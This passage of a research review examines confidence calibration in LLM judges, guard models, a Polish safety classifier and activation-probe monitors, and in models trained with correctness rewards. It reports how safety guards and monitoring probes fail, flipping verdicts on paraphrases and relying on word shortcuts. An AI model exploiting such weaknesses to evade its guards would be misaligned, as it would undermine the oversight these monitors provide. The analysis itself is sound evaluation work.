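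| Model | Method | Squared error against vote shares | Agreement with majority | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | No training | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 pairs, ten labels | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50,000 pairs, one label | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No training | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
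| Qwen-2.5-7B | Temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,000 pairs, ten labels | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50,000 pairs, one label | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

More pairs with one label each gave better results on every measure. Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of pairs, but the training method changed too, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement. Temperature scaling gave Gemma the lowest ECE of all, but it can't explain the rise in agreement with the majority. Training on majority labels might have produced a similar rise, but the comparison didn't include either model trained that way.

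The labels also came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than from people. Li and colleagues had it judge each pair while playing randomly chosen personas, so the vote shares describe how one model's verdicts vary, which may differ from how people disagree.

These 1,000 test pairs involved no distribution shift. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on the PandaLM test set, in which three people judged each of about 1,000 comparisons. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues report no result for Gemma without judge training. The trained judge's verdicts evidently held up on new comparisons, but it is unknown whether its probabilities remained calibrated, because they report no calibration measure on this set.

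Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs, up from 50% when it stated a confidence without training. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which probably explains much of the improvement.

### Guard models that score paraphrases alike

A guard model's safety score can change when only the wording of a response changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a model that scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 0.98 safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 0.41.

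Their remedy needs no human labels. They generated paraphrases of each answer, had the guard model score them, and computed one target from the scores. Training then reduced the average absolute difference between each score and the target. Using the mean as the target pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy, so they chose a percentile that depends on the shape of the scores' distribution. For example, if a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is around the 25th percentile, close to the main group.

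They trained six guard models on paraphrases from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and tested them on BeaverTails, a separate collection of chatbot answers with human safety labels:

| Guard model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
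| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |

Pinneri and Louizos report that ECE fell by up to 40%, but the largest fall in these results is 35%. Their accuracy gains of 2–5% are relative, or one to three percentage points in five of the six models. Still, these are gains on data from another source, which most calibration losses have not produced.

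ECE rose for both Granite models, the only ones that were well calibrated before training. Their best temperatures after training were 0.75 and 0.57, so training had left them underconfident, as some recent image models are.

Temperature scaling alone lowered ECE slightly more than consistency training did for LLaMA Guard, and clearly more for ShieldGemma, but temperature scaling requires labelled data. The two methods worked best together. For LLaMA Guard 1B, ECE was 0.181 with temperature scaling, 0.186 with consistency training and 0.120 with both.

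Pinneri and Louizos also argue that better calibration makes a model more consistent. In their experiment, temperature scaling reduced the rate of changed verdicts among ShieldGemma's ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%. The rate fell only because temperature scaling changed which answers counted as ambiguous. It never changes the predicted class, so it can't remove any changed verdicts, as they acknowledge in their appendix.

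They also tested paraphrases in styles missing from the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. Training usually made the models change their verdicts less often. But for the larger Granite model, the share of confidently safe answers with at least one changed verdict rose from 19% to 27%. They did not measure calibration on these styles.

Consistency training also assumes that every paraphrase should get the same score, which is doubtful for contested content. One of their examples pairs a formal sentence about people returning to their "national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country". Many people would find the second more hostile. A guard model that scores both alike is more consistent but may predict people's reactions less accurately.

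### A Polish classifier on unfamiliar prompts

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier that gives separate probabilities for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tried two standard changes to its training. Class weighting gives examples of rarer categories more influence during training. Mean pooling averages the features of all the words in a text, whereas the original version uses a single summary vector.

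They tested all three versions on validation data similar to the training data and on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 prompts that mostly ask for help with crimes. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories:

| Version | Macro F1, validation | Macro F1, shifted | ECE, shifted | Brier score, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.911 | 0.699 | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| Class weighting | 0.914 | 0.656 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
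| Mean pooling | 0.914 | 0.606 | 0.109 | 0.093 |

Both changes raised the validation score but lowered the score on the shifted prompts and worsened calibration. A developer who looked only at validation data would have picked the version with the worst F1 on the shifted prompts.

However, the evidence that these changes harm robustness is weak. The validation gains are less than 0.3 points. Only four of the shifted prompts are vulgar and only 18 are sexual, so the 95% interval for the original version's F1 runs from 0.49 to 0.80. Górski and colleagues had also chosen the original version partly for its results on these prompts, which would make almost any later change look worse. On four other Polish test sets, they found no differences between the three versions beyond noise.

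They describe the classifier as underconfident under shift, but by the definition used here it was overconfident. In an earlier version, the average crime probability on texts about crime was 0.83 on validation data and 0.19 on the shifted prompts. A probability of 0.19 for crime means 0.81 for "not crime", which is a confident wrong answer. The classifier's ranking held up better in some categories, with an AUROC of 0.94 for self-harm and 0.93 for sexual content, but 0.72 for crime.

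Recalibration worked only for the mix of texts it was fitted to. Górski and colleagues fitted temperatures and decision thresholds to a third of the shifted prompts, which raised macro F1 on the rest from 0.49 to 0.70. Because 97% of the prompts involve crime, the fitted classifier also flagged every safe text as crime. Refitting it on data that included safe texts cut these false alarms to 5.5%, but macro F1 on the shifted prompts fell back to 0.50.

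### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a chatbot's output could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic texts and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and posts about mental health.

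The best probes ranked conversations well on average, with a mean AUROC above 0.91, but their calibration varied between datasets. It was worst on the mental health posts, where ranking was also relatively poor, and on a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test examples. The probes mostly underestimated how likely a conversation was to be high-stakes, so a monitor that flagged only conversations scored above 0.5 would miss some high-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the conversations closest to the median score to a larger model. This method requires a useful ranking but not accurate probabilities.

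The probes also learned shortcuts. One classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

These tests contain few contested cases, although what counts as high-stakes is partly a matter of opinion. GPT-4o labeled the conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous or labeled with low confidence. They also balanced each test set so that half the conversations were high-stakes. The proportion would probably be different in actual use, which would change the probe's calibration again.

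### Why rewarding correct answers breeds overconfidence

Other researchers train language models to state confidence in answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but the first is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind. Choosing the first answer 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.52, while always choosing it earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty, even though it is still wrong 40% of the time.

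Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. For a single question, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model can reach the maximum by giving one correct response a probability of 1. Their theorem that every optimum has this form is too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. But the reward never penalises certainty, which is enough to explain the problem. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a set of competition maths problems.

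Adding a calibration term to the same reward can reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between gradients. If a model's correct responses tend to be its more confident ones, making them more likely also raises its average confidence, whereas a calibration reward lowers confidence when the model is already overconfident. Their formula for the calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed, so it omits the effect of rising accuracy on the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.35.

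Their solution rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. It reduced Qwen3-8B's average ECE across five maths benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as training on correctness alone.

### How far trained confidence carries over

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence learned on maths carries over to other questions. Its models state their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first is the share of the model's sampled attempts at the question that are correct, and the target for the second is 1 if the answer given is correct and 0 if it isn't. Both use squared-error rewards like the one for judges, alongside a reward for correctness.

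They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 maths problems. They then tested the confidence stated after answering on other maths problems and on three new question sets: GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which ask for short facts. These are the ECE values:

| Questions | 7B, before training | 7B, correctness only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, before training | 30B, correctness only | 30B, CALIBER |
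|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Training on correctness alone worsened calibration more on the new questions than on maths. CALIBER greatly improved calibration on all four sets, but much of its advantage disappeared on SimpleQA, where the models were right only 5% of the time.

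The training again improved the models' confidence estimates rather than their accuracy, which stayed within two points of the models trained on correctness alone and was usually slightly lower. Ranking improved too. The larger model's AUROC for errors rose from about 0.5, which is chance level, to between 0.67 and 0.86 across the four sets. The smaller model's AUROC on GPQA was 0.585, almost the same as before any of this training. Finlay and colleagues did not compare CALIBER with temperature scaling, which might achieve part of the reduction in ECE with less computation.

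Good calibration on maths did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the targets for the two confidences swapped. The smaller of these models had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on maths (0.024 against 0.028) but a higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). It was also worse calibrated than CALIBER on the other two new datasets.

### From checkable answers to contested ones

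A model that is unsure about a maths problem lacks knowledge or skill, and better reasoning can justify a confidence near 1. But if 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the probability that a random person would call it toxic is 0.6, however well the model reasons. CALIBER's first target measures how often the model's attempts match a reference answer, so whether the target reflects one person's verdict or the majority's depends on the choice of reference. If the model always answers "toxic" for this comment, the target is 1 when the reference is the majority label, and averages 0.6 when each reference is one random person's verdict.

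The shifts also differ in whether the standard for a correct answer changes. GPQA and SimpleQA cover new subjects but keep the same standard as maths. A model can learn that its answers to obscure questions are often wrong and lower its confidence on similar questions. A change of annotators changes the standard without giving the model such a cue, so a model that reliably lowers its confidence on obscure questions could still be confidently wrong about the new group's judgements.

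The PandaLM comparisons could provide a first test of this for judges, since they use new texts and each has three human votes. Li and colleagues could score the stated probabilities against the individual votes and average the scores over all 1,000 comparisons. Until someone does this, the closest evidence on contested judgements is the toxicity experiment with a changed annotator pool, which used a much smaller model.
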